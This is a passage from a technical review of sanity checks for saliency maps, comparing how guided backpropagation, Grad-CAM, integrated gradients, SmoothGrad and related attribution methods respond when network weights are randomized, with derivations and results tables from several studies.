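| 1 | (2, 1) | (1, 2) | 0.80 |
| 2 | (5, 4) | (4, 5) | 0.976 |
| 3 | (14, 13) | (13, 14) | 0.997 |

After three layers, the starting signal hardly affects the result, so the maps for two classes such as "cat" and "dog" are practically the same.

The theorem requires the matrices to approach a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are orthogonal. Fully connected layers satisfy this. In a convolutional layer with 1 × 1 filters, positions don't mix, so the signal only converges separately at each position. Overlapping filters make it converge across the image too, but more slowly than in fully connected layers. In a simulation, the product of non-negative random matrices shaped like the layers of VGG-16 converged to a single direction, up to rounding error, after seven multiplications.

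Guided backpropagation doesn't meet the main condition of the rank-1 theorem, because it clips the signal but doesn't change the layer's weights, which can be negative. Because of the clipping, the backward pass is also no longer a plain product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues therefore say that guided backpropagation fails in a different way, and they refer to Nie and colleagues for the theory. Some people wrongly cite the rank-1 theorem as the reason it fails.

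Sixt and colleagues replaced the backward signal at a chosen layer with random numbers and continued the backward pass down to the image. They then measured the cosine similarity between the results for different random signals, using 200 images and five signals per image. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the similarity was at least 0.99 for all the methods that modify the backward pass, except DeepLIFT and a version of LRP equivalent to gradient × input. That is higher than the 0.92 from clipping alone for 15 layers, as you would expect if the active filters also share a direction.

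In a parameter randomization test on VGG-16, randomizing the top layer did not change the guided backpropagation map. DeepLIFT was the only modified backpropagation method to pass. It lets positive and negative contributions influence each other as they propagate back through the network, and a version without this mixing converged like the other methods. Discarding or separating negative evidence seems to be the common cause of failure, though a single theorem does not cover every case.

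### Guided Grad-CAM

None of this explains why Guided Grad-CAM should fail. It multiplies the guided backpropagation map by the Grad-CAM map, and Adebayo and colleagues report that Grad-CAM changes under cascading randomization but Guided Grad-CAM doesn't. If only the Grad-CAM map changes, the product has to change wherever the guided backpropagation map isn't zero.

For example, guided backpropagation might give the row of four cells used earlier for Grad-CAM the values (1, 5, 2, 3) both before and after we randomize the top layer.

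| Top layer | Grad-CAM | Guided Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | (0, 8, 3, 0) | (0, 40, 6, 0) |
| Random, first draw | (0, 0, 0, 6) | (0, 0, 0, 18) |
| Random, second draw | (0, 4, 3, 3) | (0, 20, 6, 9) |
| Random, third draw | (0, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

In Inception v3, Grad-CAM's importance numbers come directly from the top layer's weights. If those weights are random with mean zero, the total in any cell where some feature map responds is as likely to be negative as positive. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, so each such cell has an even chance of going blank, and Guided Grad-CAM is then blank there too. A correct implementation would almost certainly show these blank cells.

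The reviewer who asked about the implementation in the submission by Adebayo and colleagues had noticed that the Guided Grad-CAM maps in the draft figures looked pixel for pixel the same as the guided backpropagation maps next to them. In one example, Grad-CAM gave the top left corner of the image a score of zero, but the corner was not blank in the Guided Grad-CAM map. The reviewer thought the Grad-CAM maps looked right, so it seems that either the code was not multiplying the two maps or the figures did not show the result.

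The published appendix correctly defines Guided Grad-CAM as a product, but the conclusion of "no change" stayed in the paper. The bug that Sixt and colleagues confirmed also affected Guided Grad-CAM, but the erratum discusses only guided backpropagation. So the reviewer's objection was never clearly resolved in public.

Later accounts mostly repeat the conclusion that both guided methods fail. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* lists both as not passing and cites Sixt and colleagues, who did not test Guided Grad-CAM. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* extends its remarks on guided backpropagation to Guided Grad-CAM on the grounds that a product inherits the problems of its factors. This is only partly right, because the product also inherits Grad-CAM's sensitivity. The main evidence that Guided Grad-CAM fails is therefore still the original experiments.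 Older evidence also counts against the claim that its maps don't change under randomization. In the study by Selvaraju and colleagues, crowd workers identified the class more often with Guided Grad-CAM than with guided backpropagation alone, which is hard to explain if the maps don't depend on the top layer.

A correct run would probably give a mixed result. Randomizing the top layer should move, spread or erase the bright patch, while the lines inside any remaining patch should change little. Sixt and colleagues saw something similar with a composite version of LRP, which uses the rule equivalent to gradient × input in the fully connected layers and a converging rule in the convolutional ones. When they randomized VGG-16, the brightness of each region in the LRP maps changed, but the fine structure within each region remained. You can use a map like that to see roughly where the evidence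 for a class is, but you can learn little from its detail about what the upper layers did with that part of the image.

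## Did integrated gradients and gradient × input pass or fail?

Adebayo and colleagues reported a split result for integrated gradients and gradient × input. When you randomize the model's weights, both methods' maps change if you keep the signs of the scores, but the maps for a photograph hardly seem to change if you drop the signs.

The junco's outline stayed recognizable in the cascading runs on Inception v3, although the signed Spearman correlation dropped to about zero almost immediately. The Spearman correlation between absolute maps stayed high, as did SSIM and HOG similarity. The input's structure also stayed visible under independent randomization, whichever layer was randomized.

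Maps can get a high similarity score even when they keep their signs, since Adebayo and colleagues computed SSIM and HOG similarity on signed maps. Of the four measures, only the signed Spearman correlation reliably penalizes a pixel for switching from evidence for the class to evidence against it.

### The reply by Sundararajan and Taly

Sundararajan and Taly attributed the high correlations in the workshop paper by Adebayo and colleagues to the dropped signs and the black pixels, which always score zero when the baseline is black. They argued that the workshop results did not show integrated gradients to be untrustworthy, but they did not claim to show that it is trustworthy.

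Nearly 80% of a typical MNIST image is black, so the trained and random networks' maps share a lot of zeros. These raise the correlation between absolute maps because they tie for the lowest rank in both. Even if the other scores are unrelated, the two maps agree about which pixels rank low and which rank high. Suppose a share *z* of the pixels is zero in both maps and the remaining scores are positive and independent. If tied pixels get their average rank, the Spearman correlation for a large image is

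$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

| Share of pixels that are zero in both maps | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.27 |
| 25% | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.86 |
| 80% | 0.98 |

Sundararajan and Taly found the same effect by simulation. Two random positive vectors of 784 numbers, the size of an MNIST image, had a correlation above 0.8 when they were both zero in the same half of their positions. The correlation of nearly 1 in the workshop paper is therefore about what you'd expect from the black background alone.

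They then repeated the cascade on 50 MNIST images and computed the correlation in different ways:

| Signs | Pixels compared | Spearman correlation after randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | All | Nearly 1 |
| Dropped | Only those that are not black | About 0.4 |
| Kept | All | Falls to 0 |

The table shows that keeping the signs is enough to make the correlation disappear, although their abstract says it disappears once you correct for both problems. In a random network's signed map, about half of the nonzero scores are negative, so the black pixels' shared zeros fall in the middle of the ranking and no longer create agreement. If you only leave out the black pixels, the correlation is still about 0.4.

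The remaining correlation of 0.4 comes from multiplying by the input. Once the output layer is random, the gradients are effectively random too, but they are still multiplied by the same image. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied images by random vectors and got an average correlation of 0.424 on the nonblack pixels, with a 99% confidence interval from 0.413 to 0.437.

A rough calculation gives a similar number. Write the sizes of two scores for the same pixel as |*xu*| and |*xv*|, where *u* and *v* are independent draws from a normal distribution. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, and only log |*x*| is common to both. If *V* is the variance of log |*x*| across pixels, the correlation between the logarithms is

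$$\frac{V}{V + \pi^2/8}$$

For pixel values spread evenly between 0 and 1, *V* is 1 and the correlation is 0.45. This is an ordinary correlation of logarithms, so it only approximates the Spearman correlation. If all the pixels had the same value, *V* and the correlation would both be 0. The input factor therefore matters more when the pixel values vary more in relative terms.

The most useful result in the reply is that 0.4 is close to 0.424. This means that, on MNIST, the trained and random networks' absolute maps have little in common beyond the image itself. A correlation of 0.4 looks like partial insensitivity when compared with 0 or with the plain gradient, but it looks like a pass when compared with 0.424.

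### What Adebayo and colleagues accepted

In the NeurIPS paper, Adebayo and colleagues accept the point about signs by adding signed maps and correlations. They also say that the input dominates "especially for sparse inputs", which fits the point about black pixels.

They maintained that the maps could still mislead a viewer, because naive visual inspection does not distinguish networks with a similar structure but very different weights. Their ImageNet results support this argument, and the reply, which discussed only MNIST, had not addressed them. Few photographs are 80% black, so shared zeros can't explain why the bird remains visible.

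Sundararajan and Taly had also addressed the visual problem by drawing positive and negative scores in separate colours. As they randomized the network, parts of a handwritten 8 visibly switched from positive to negative. The trained network's maps highlighted entire strokes, while the random networks' maps looked disjointed. A viewer has to look at the colours to notice this difference, because the digit is still visible in the random networks' maps.

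They also pointed out that scaling every map to the same range removes information about magnitude. The integrated gradients scores sum to the change in the logit, by completeness, and this total approached zero as they randomized the network. Seeing the total next to the map would give a viewer a further warning, but that warning depends on how the weights are randomized. The reply describes the workshop procedure, in which the random weights have a standard deviation of only 0.01, small enough to make all the logits small. Larger random weights could give a large total for a network that has learned nothing.

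Neither side tested how people read saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues inferred what an analyst would notice from their own impression of the pictures, and Sundararajan and Taly agreed that how viewers interpret the maps needs more work. The disagreement that remained after the NeurIPS paper was about perception, so their experiments could not settle it.

### A fixed image multiplied by random numbers

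To explain why the outline persisted, Adebayo and colleagues ran a test without a network. For an ImageNet image *x*, they drew two random vectors *u* and *v* of the same size to stand in for the gradients of two unrelated networks. They then compared *x* ⊙ *u* with *x* ⊙ *v* on all their similarity measures. They drew the vectors from both truncated normal and uniform distributions.

"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" reports that the input dominated its product with random vectors, even when those vectors changed drastically. It concludes that methods that multiply by the input could "conceivably mostly return the input" when the gradients look like noise, as they often do.

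The reason is similar to the earlier one for gradient maps with a random top layer. If each entry of *u* has mean 0 and standard deviation *σ*, the sign of each score is random, but its typical size is *σ*|*x*ᵢ|. A map of absolute scores is therefore a noisy picture of the image, in which bright pixels tend to get high scores. This is also why the signed rank correlation can be zero while the object remains visible.

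A reviewer of the submission by Adebayo and colleagues had seen a version of this experiment on MNIST and was only partly convinced. The reviewer thought the effect mostly came from MNIST's black areas and expected large enough noise to change the rank correlation on ImageNet. Adebayo and colleagues added ImageNet results after the reviews and report in the published paper that the effect persists there, but they don't explain what it means for the noise to "increase". If *u* and *v* simply get larger, the rankings don't change, so the noise level wouldn't affect the Spearman correlation even if the input were irrelevant.

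The reviewer also objected that input-multiplied methods give the value zero a special role. That makes some sense in MNIST, where zero means there is no stroke, but there is no obvious reason why black should count for less than grey or white in a photograph. The reviewer considered this the main reason to avoid these methods, and saw the randomization test result as a side effect of it. Which pixels get low scores also depends on the encoding. Software for Inception networks commonly scales pixel values to the range from −1 to 1, so zero is mid-grey.

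The experiment shows that the input factor is enough to preserve an outline. It doesn't show how much of the outline in a real integrated gradients map comes from that factor, because the gradients of a random convolutional network aren't independent from pixel to pixel. They can have edges of their own, as the single-filter example showed.

### The linear case

In a linear model, the separation between network and input is exact. Let *f*(*x*) = *w*·*x*. The gradient is *w* everywhere, including at every point between the baseline *x*′ and the input, so integrated gradients gives

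$$E_{\text{IG}}(x) = (x - x') \odot \int_0^1 w\, d\alpha = (x - x') \odot w$$

Adebayo and colleagues print *wα* inside the integral instead of *w*, which produces the extra factor of one half mentioned earlier. Without it, the scores satisfy completeness, a property that the researchers themselves mention in a footnote:

$$\sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i = w \cdot x - w \cdot x' = f(x) - f(x')$$

The *α* probably comes from differentiating *f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) with respect to *x*, which gives a factor of *α* by the chain rule. The method requires the derivative of *f* itself, evaluated at *x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′). This mistake is easy to make with the usual notation for integrated gradients, and the 2020 version of the preprint still contains it.

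The slip doesn't affect the argument, because halving every score changes neither the ranking nor the normalized map. If random weights *r* replace *w*, the gradient map changes from *w* to *r*, which is white noise. The integrated gradients map becomes (*x* − *x*′) ⊙ *r*, which Adebayo and colleagues describe as a noisy version of the input image. With a baseline of zero, this map is *x* ⊙ *r*, the product in their fixed-input experiment, and gradient × input gives the same map.

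So in the linear case both methods do respond to every weight (except at pixels equal to the baseline).

### Integrated gradients without the input factor

In *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the input factor directly by leaving it out. They compared ordinary integrated gradients, which they call "global", with a "local" version that is only the average gradient along the path, without the multiplication by *x* − *x*′.

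They randomized an Inception network from the top down, with ten random draws at each stage. From the third stage on, the local maps looked random, while the global maps still showed the structure of the image. The SSIM between the original and randomized networks' maps was almost half as high for local maps as for global maps. Averaging over ten images gave a similar pattern.

This is good evidence that the input factor causes much of the visible stability, because the two versions use the same network, path and gradients. But the halved SSIM probably overstates the factor's contribution, because the maps are noisier without it, and noise alone lowers SSIM.

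The signed Spearman correlation fell to about zero for both versions once the last layer was randomized and stayed there, so it couldn't detect the difference obvious in the pictures. Someone who reports only this measure will conclude that the input factor is harmless, while reporting only SSIM may lead them to conclude that the method ignores the network.

Kokhlikyan and colleagues also noticed a numerical problem. They measured infidelity, which is high when the scores poorly predict how the output changes as the input changes. For the global version, infidelity rose from 2.8 in the trained network to more than 12 million when everything down to the Mixed_6 blocks was random. They suggest that the random network is less smooth, so the usual number of steps approximates the integral poorly. Infidelity also grows with the size of the network's outputs, which may account for part of the rise.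 Checking completeness on the random network too would help avoid mistaking an inaccurate integral for sensitivity to the weights.

### Why text gave a different result

For text, Kokhlikyan and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model, to classify sentences as positive or negative. BERT represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a long vector called an embedding. Integrated gradients scores every number in that vector, and the researchers added up those scores to get one score per token.

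The maps looked arbitrary as soon as the first layer was randomized, with or without the input factor, and their median cosine similarity with the original maps was close to zero. The researchers' explanation is that embeddings lack the strong spatial patterns of images, and that positive and negative scores cancel when you add them up.

A short calculation makes this more precise. Let *e* be the difference between a token's embedding and the baseline, and let *g* be a random gradient whose entries are independent with standard deviation *σ*. The token's score and its typical size are

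$$s = \sum_d e_d\, g_d, \qquad \sqrt{\text{mean}(s^2)} = \sigma\,\lVert e \rVert$$

The input affects the typical size of a score only through the length of *e*. If all the tokens have embeddings of similar length, their scores have similar typical sizes, and the input factor adds no pattern. In the special case of a greyscale image, each vector has a single entry, and its length ranges from zero for a black pixel to the maximum for a white one, so the picture shows up in the scores.

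The comparison between images and text isn't quite fair, because the image results use SSIM and the text results use cosine similarity of signed scores. On images, the signed rank correlation also went to zero. Showing that text behaves differently would require comparing the absolute token scores as well. The calculation suggests that these would also change a lot, but some similarity could remain if common and rare words had embeddings of quite different lengths.

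Kokhlikyan and colleagues recommend looking at maps with and without the multiplier. This takes almost no extra computation, since the software computes the average gradient before it multiplies.

### Competition between classes

In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, Gupta and Arora (2019) kept the input factor and changed which scores appear in the map. They noticed that gradient × input maps for different classes have a lot in common. For an image of a handwritten 3, the digit was visible in the map for every class they showed, and some pixels got positive scores for several classes. Such pixels do little to explain why the network chose one class over another.

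Their method, competitive gradient × input, computes a map for every class and then filters the map for the chosen class:

1. Keep a positive score if no other class gives that pixel a higher score.
2. Keep a negative score if no other class gives that pixel a lower score.
3. Set all other scores to zero.

For example, with three classes and "bird" as the chosen class:

| | Bird | Dog | Ship | Final map |
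|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Pixel 2 | 4 | 6 | −1 | 0 |
| Pixel 3 | −3 | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Pixel 4 | −1 | −2 | 3 | 0 |

Comparing scores between classes only makes sense if they are on the same scale. In a ReLU network without biases, multiplying the input by a positive number *λ* multiplies every logit by *λ*. If *f* is the logit for a class, differentiating *f*(*λx*) = *λf*(*x*) at *λ* = 1 gives *x* · ∇*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x*), so the class's scores add up to its logit. With biases, the sum and the logit aren't exactly equal, but Gupta and Arora found a roughly linear relationship between them on VGG-19.

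In a network with a random top layer, no class has any systematic advantage at any pixel. Gupta and Arora argue that with *k* classes, a pixel therefore becomes zero with probability 1 − 1/*k*. That counts only the chance of having the highest score. Their rule also keeps the lowest negative scores, so if the scores are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the share of pixels that survive is

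$$\frac{2\,(1 - 2^{-k})}{k}$$

| Number of classes | Share of pixels that survive |
|---|---|
| 2 | 75% |
| 10 | 20% |
| 1,000 | 0.2% |

With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, the competitive map should be almost blank after randomization. On VGG-19, the map for a bird did nearly disappear when any single layer was random, and at the first step of a cascade, when only the top layer was random. Ordinary gradient × input showed the bird in every case. Dropping the signs did not change this contrast. The researchers also applied the competition to layer-wise relevance propagation on VGG-16, where it removed much, but not all, of the bird's structure.

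Gupta and Arora also needed to explain why the trained network's map doesn't go blank. The chosen class usually has a much higher logit, perhaps two to four times the others, so its gradient is more strongly aligned with the input. Each class also concentrates its scores on relatively few pixels. If each uses 20% of the pixels and the choices are unrelated, two classes overlap on only 4%. They support the argument with a simplified model, simulations, and examples in which the competitive maps look about as good as ordinary ones.

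Competition addresses the outline problem, but it makes the test result depend on the number of classes. In a two-class medical network, about three quarters of the pixels would keep their scores in the random network, so the outline of an X-ray would probably remain. Competition can also exaggerate small changes. If the bird's score at a pixel falls from 10 to 9.9 while the dog's stays at 9.95, the final score falls from 10 to 0. A large change in a competitive map is therefore weaker evidence that the underlying scores changed much.

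### Other inputs and baselines

The kind of data also affects whether multiplying by the input causes trouble. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) used both methods to explain a weather forecasting network and concluded that they do well on the randomization test. The baseline was the climatological mean of each variable, so a variable's score is zero where it equals its mean. The mean is a more natural zero point for weather data than black is for images.

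They randomized all the weights with five seeds and compared the random networks' maps with one another and with the trained network's. During Hurricane Laura, the trained network's integrated gradients maps were always less similar to the random networks' maps than the random networks' maps were to each other. Tests on 50 randomly chosen forecasts and 50 with especially large errors gave the same result. The researchers used Pearson correlation on the maps because most scores were almost zero, which would have inflated the Spearman correlation much as MNIST's black pixels did.

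Lucatelli and colleagues also compared the maps with the input itself and found almost no correlation between the spatial patterns. This does not rule out dependence on the input, because if *u* is random with mean zero, the product *x* ⊙ *u* is uncorrelated with *x* even though *x* determines the size of every score. They found some resemblance when they compared each weather variable's total absolute score with its total magnitude in the input. But when they removed variables from the input, integrated gradients predicted the effect on the forecast better than the variables' magnitude did, so magnitude alone does not explain the scores.

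### What the verdict depends on

The evidence better supports a pass for the scores themselves. Both formulas contain the gradient, the signs of the scores change when the weights change, and on MNIST the remaining similarity between absolute maps is about what the image alone would produce. Integrated gradients does depend on the network, contrary to a claim that some summaries attribute to the 2018 paper.

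A fail is more reasonable when a heatmap of a photograph shows only absolute values. A radiologist who sees a clear outline of a lung in such a map can't tell whether the network learned to use the lung or the lung is simply bright in the X-ray. Showing the signs of the values helps only if the radiologist can interpret them, which nobody in this dispute tested.

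## Do later runs and later accounts agree with the original verdicts?

Runs published in 2026 support the 2018 verdicts that gradients and Grad-CAM pass. SmoothGrad, which got no explicit verdict in 2018, also changes a lot when the whole network is randomized, but hardly at all when only the top is. The new results don't cover guided backpropagation or Guided Grad-CAM. The best retests of guided backpropagation are still the one by Sixt and colleagues and the one in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. Both confirmed that its maps depend little on the upper layers.

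### The runs and their numbers

*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) reports the broadest run, which covers more than ten methods on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ViT-B/16. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a model that cuts an image into patches and combines information from them through attention layers. The test uses 565 ImageNet photographs, randomizes weights with Kaiming initialization, and compares saliency maps by absolute Spearman correlation and HOG similarity.

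Saini and Manikandan (2026), in *FedXCrop*, trained MobileNetV2, a small convolutional network, to recognize crop diseases from photographs of leaves. It classified 99.4% of the test images correctly. They then randomized its parameters from the top down in six stages and used Spearman correlation to compare each method's maps, Grad-CAM and SmoothGrad, with the original maps for 40 pictures of apple leaves. Neither method's maps contained negative scores in their setup.

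Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, randomized only the three fully connected layers at the top of VGG-16 and kept the trained weights in all 13 convolutional layers. They used signed Spearman correlation, HOG similarity and SSIM.

The table below also includes the earlier qZACH-ViT results by Angelakis, which compare patches instead of individual pixels.

| Method | Network | Random part | Spearman | HOG | Study |
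|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | VGG-16 | All | 0.013 | 0.009 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| Gradient | ResNet-50 | All but normalization | 0.148 | 0.134 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| Gradient | ViT-B/16 | Most weights | −0.003 | 0.041 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| Gradient | VGG-16 | Top three layers | 0.416 | 0.188 | Zimmermann and Loho |
| SmoothGrad | VGG-16 | All | 0.084 | 0.101 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
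| SmoothGrad | ResNet-50 | All but normalization | 0.233 | 0.214 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| SmoothGrad | ViT-B/16 | Most weights | 0.010 | 0.038 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| SmoothGrad | MobileNetV2 | Top layer | 0.746 | – | Saini and Manikandan |
| SmoothGrad | MobileNetV2 | Top layer and last block | 0.808 | – | Saini and Manikandan |
| SmoothGrad | MobileNetV2 | All | 0.256 | – | Saini and Manikandan |
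| Grad-CAM | VGG-16 | All | −0.007 | 0.069 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| Grad-CAM | ResNet-50 | All but normalization | 0.020 | 0.072 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| Grad-CAM | MobileNetV2 | Top layer | 0.392 | – | Saini and Manikandan |
| Grad-CAM | MobileNetV2 | All | 0.177 | – | Saini and Manikandan |
| Grad-CAM | qZACH-ViT | All | 0.028 | – | Angelakis |
| Integrated gradients | VGG-16 | All | 0.207 | 0.348 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
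| Integrated gradients | ResNet-50 | All but normalization | 0.277 | 0.424 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| Integrated gradients | ViT-B/16 | Most weights | 0.272 | 0.362 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| Integrated gradients | VGG-16 | Top three layers | 0.102 | 0.303 | Zimmermann and Loho |
| Integrated gradients | qZACH-ViT | All | 0.086 | – | Angelakis |
| LRP-ε | VGG-16 | All | 0.341 | 0.457 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
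| LRP-ε | ResNet-50 | All but normalization | 0.250 | 0.393 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| LRP-ε | ViT-B/16 | Most weights | 0.165 | 0.300 | *Playing the Network Backward* |
| Deconvolution | VGG-16 | Top three layers | 0.999 | 0.985 | Zimmermann and Loho |
| Built-in map | qZACH-ViT | All | −0.163 | – | Angelakis |

You can compare methods within a study, but mostly not between studies. The two VGG-16 results for the gradient, 0.013 and 0.416, come from different depths of randomization, and the two results for integrated gradients also differ in whether the correlation keeps the signs. The patch correlations for qZACH-ViT are on another scale.

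### Gradients, Grad-CAM and the input factor

*Playing the Network Backward* tests all methods on each network on the same photographs and with the same measures, so differences between their scores come from the methods. The gradient's correlation is close to zero on two networks and 0.15 on the third. Integrated gradients score 0.13 to 0.28 higher than the gradient on every network, which fits the earlier explanation that multiplying by the input preserves part of the image. LRP-ε, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation that is close to gradient × input in ReLU networks, also scores higher than the gradient on all three.

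The 2018 paper reported that the absolute correlation for integrated gradients stayed high, but the later values of 0.21 to 0.28 are not very high. The studies used different networks and possibly different ways of combining the colour channels, so it is hard to tell what caused the difference.

Grad-CAM's correlation is practically zero on VGG-16 and ResNet-50. On MobileNetV2 it falls from 0.39 with a random top layer to 0.18 with a fully random network. The remaining 0.18 is probably due to the photographs. Saini and Manikandan note that the leaves in these photographs are consistently positioned against a uniform background. Even two unrelated networks may therefore both respond more to the leaf than to the background.

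The value of 0.39 may be slightly inflated. The researchers compute each map for the class that the network predicts, but they don't say whether they kept the original class after randomizing the network. A random network gives its highest logit to the class whose importance numbers happen to favour the strongest feature maps. If the software switched to that class, the Grad-CAM map would tend to be bright wherever the features are active, as the original map often is.

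A low average correlation can hide large differences between networks. Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM with different importance numbers, has a correlation of 0.18 on VGG-16 and −0.50 on ResNet-50. The negative value means the random network's map tends to be bright where the trained network's map is dark. The map has clearly changed, but the two maps are still related, whereas a correlation near zero would suggest they were not.

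### Why SmoothGrad seems to fail on one network

Saini and Manikandan conclude that SmoothGrad partly fails the test, because its correlation stays at 0.75 to 0.81 until they randomize the blocks below the last one. They attribute this correlation to low-level image structure that doesn't depend on what the classifier learned.

The early stages do not support that explanation. When only the top layer is random, the typical size of each score still depends on the trained layers below, as with gradients. These maps drop the signs of the scores, so you would expect a high correlation. The high correlation shows that the map contains little information about the top layer, but the information it does contain can come from learned features as well as from the image.

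Randomizing the last block adds little for a similar reason. This block is a 1 × 1 convolution, which mixes the feature maps at each position but moves no information between positions. At the next stage, the correlation fell to 0.32, but the researchers randomized four blocks at once, so it's unclear which of the four mattered most.

The fully random network provides the best evidence about image structure. The correlation there is 0.26, compared with 0.18 for Grad-CAM, so the two methods differ little by that point. SmoothGrad also scores between 0.01 and 0.23 on the three networks in *Playing the Network Backward*. Differences in depth therefore explain most of the apparent disagreement between the studies.

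*FedXCrop* also contains a useful reference point. The researchers trained further copies of MobileNetV2 by federated learning, in which several clients (here, simulated farms) train on their own images and a server averages the resulting weights. They compared these networks' maps with those of the network trained in the ordinary way:

| Compared with the original network | Grad-CAM | SmoothGrad |
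|---|---|---|
| Separately trained networks | 0.74 to 0.76 | 0.61 to 0.67 |
| Random top layer | 0.39 | 0.75 |
| Fully random | 0.18 | 0.26 |

Randomizing the top layer changes a SmoothGrad map less than retraining the network does. But fully randomizing one of two trained networks removes much of the agreement between their maps, so the maps do depend on training. The comparison is approximate because the first row averages over 380 images from all 38 classes, while the other rows use only apple leaves. All the trained networks also started from the same ImageNet weights, which probably made their maps more alike.

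SmoothGrad's brightest pixel fell on diseased tissue in 62% of the images, compared with 32% for Grad-CAM and about 16% by chance. The researchers warn against taking SmoothGrad's higher score at face value, since disease spots have strong contrast and any method that responds to the image would highlight them. The warning is sensible, although trained lower layers could also respond to the spots without the top layer making much use of them.

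### Networks that were not fully random

A run labeled "full randomization" can still keep some trained values. In *Playing the Network Backward*, only VGG-16 was fully random, because it has no normalization layers. ResNet-50 kept its trained batch-normalization values, which may have contributed to its higher gradient correlation.

ViT-B/16 kept more. Its normalization layers, position information and class token (an extra vector that collects information for the classification) stayed as they were. So did the projections that prepare the inputs to each attention step. The network has 12 blocks with a width of 768, and each block's projections form a matrix of 768 × 2,304 weights, so together they contain about 21 million of its 86 million parameters. The code re-initialized convolutional and linear layers, and PyTorch stores these projections separately from its ordinary linear layers,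 which may be why it skipped them. (Another passage in the appendix implies that the map test did randomize these projections in at least one block, so the exact state of the network is unclear.)

Even so, the gradient's correlation on this network was −0.003, so leftover trained weights don't necessarily make maps similar. But they make it harder to attribute a high score to the image or the architecture. The study's highest correlation, 0.454, came from a version of layer-wise relevance propagation on ViT-B/16, and the weights that stayed trained could account for some of it.

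Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, also concluded that pretraining on a large dataset makes the maps depend more on the learned weights. They compared 11 ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers on two chest X-ray datasets and one of pet photographs, using five methods that included gradients, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM. A plausible reason is that a network trained only on a few thousand images keeps more of its random starting state, so replacing its weights changes less.

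The comparison behind this conclusion is fairly narrow. Only ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 were tested both with and without pretraining, while both transformers were pretrained. On two of the datasets, the pretrained DenseNet-121 also failed to converge in any of its three runs. The result is still a reason to read similarity scores and pass/fail verdicts as describing a method on a particular trained network rather than the method in general.

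### When the measures disagree

Zimmermann and Loho introduce three methods, SplitGrad, SplitCAM and SplitLRP. All three split a trained network into two networks with only non-negative weights, whose outputs differ by exactly the original logit, and then compute maps from those networks. The researchers tested six settings each of SplitGrad and SplitCAM and four of SplitLRP:

| Method | Spearman | HOG | SSIM |
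|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.416 | 0.188 | 0.353 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.102 | 0.303 | 0.584 |
| SplitGrad | 0.15 to 0.71 | 0.68 to 0.80 | 0.09 to 0.31 |
| SplitCAM | 0.10 to 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.80 | 0.15 to 0.32 |
| SplitLRP | 0.999 to 1.000 | 0.994 to 0.998 | 0.45 to 0.56 |
| Deconvolution | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.481 |

The paper concludes that SplitGrad and SplitCAM maps changed substantially more than those of all existing methods, particularly by Spearman correlation and SSIM. This is true for SSIM, but by Spearman correlation, integrated gradients changed more than almost every version of SplitGrad and SplitCAM. By HOG similarity, both the gradient and integrated gradients changed much more than any version of SplitGrad or SplitCAM.

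The gradient's Spearman correlation in this table is also misleading. The study reports signed correlations but uses the software library Captum with its default settings, under which the gradient function returns absolute values. The gradient's correlation of 0.416 is therefore computed from absolute values, while the one for integrated gradients is computed from signed values. In theory, the gradient's correlation would also be close to zero if the signs were kept.

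The maps for deconvolution and SplitLRP appear to change a lot by SSIM but hardly at all by the other two measures. A difference in scale could account for this. If one map were the other with every score multiplied by 0.4, the Spearman correlation would be 1 but SSIM would be about 0.48. The researchers describe SplitLRP as fairly insensitive to the randomization.

*Playing the Network Backward* gives a different example with LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide a photograph into regions of similar colour, hide different combinations of them and estimate each region's effect on the output. On the random VGG-16, their maps kept a HOG similarity of about 0.86, although the Spearman correlation was 0.26 for LIME and 0.08 for KernelSHAP. The region borders come from the photograph, so they stay the same while the scores inside them change. On the random ResNet-50, hiding regions no longer affected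 the output, so the maps were blank or uniform. The study sets the similarity to zero in this case because there is nothing to compare, but the zero looks like a perfect result.

A method can also do well on other evaluations and look insensitive on this test. Angelakis tested gradient attention rollout on qZACH-ViT. This method uses the attention layers and their gradients to trace how much each patch contributes. Among the methods that do not directly measure the effect of hiding each patch, it was the best at identifying patches whose removal lowers the network's score. But after randomization, its maps had a cosine similarity close to 1 with the originals, though their ranking of the patches changed, as it did with RISE. Angelakis advises caution about the method's good results on the other tests.

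### Different calculations can produce the same map

Besides comparing maps, *Playing the Network Backward* compares the calculations that produce them. It treats the backward pass as a set of random paths from the logit down to the pixels, with probabilities that depend on the weights and on which units are active. If *P* and *Q* are the path probabilities in the trained and the random network, the Hellinger distance between them is

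$$H = \sqrt{1 - \sum_{\text{paths}} \sqrt{P(\text{path})\,Q(\text{path})}}$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities are identical and 1 if the networks have no path in common. When layers were randomized cumulatively from the top down, the distance rose at the first randomized layer and levelled off close to its value for two unrelated random networks, which was at least 0.94 on every network. Even so, some of the maps stayed fairly similar.

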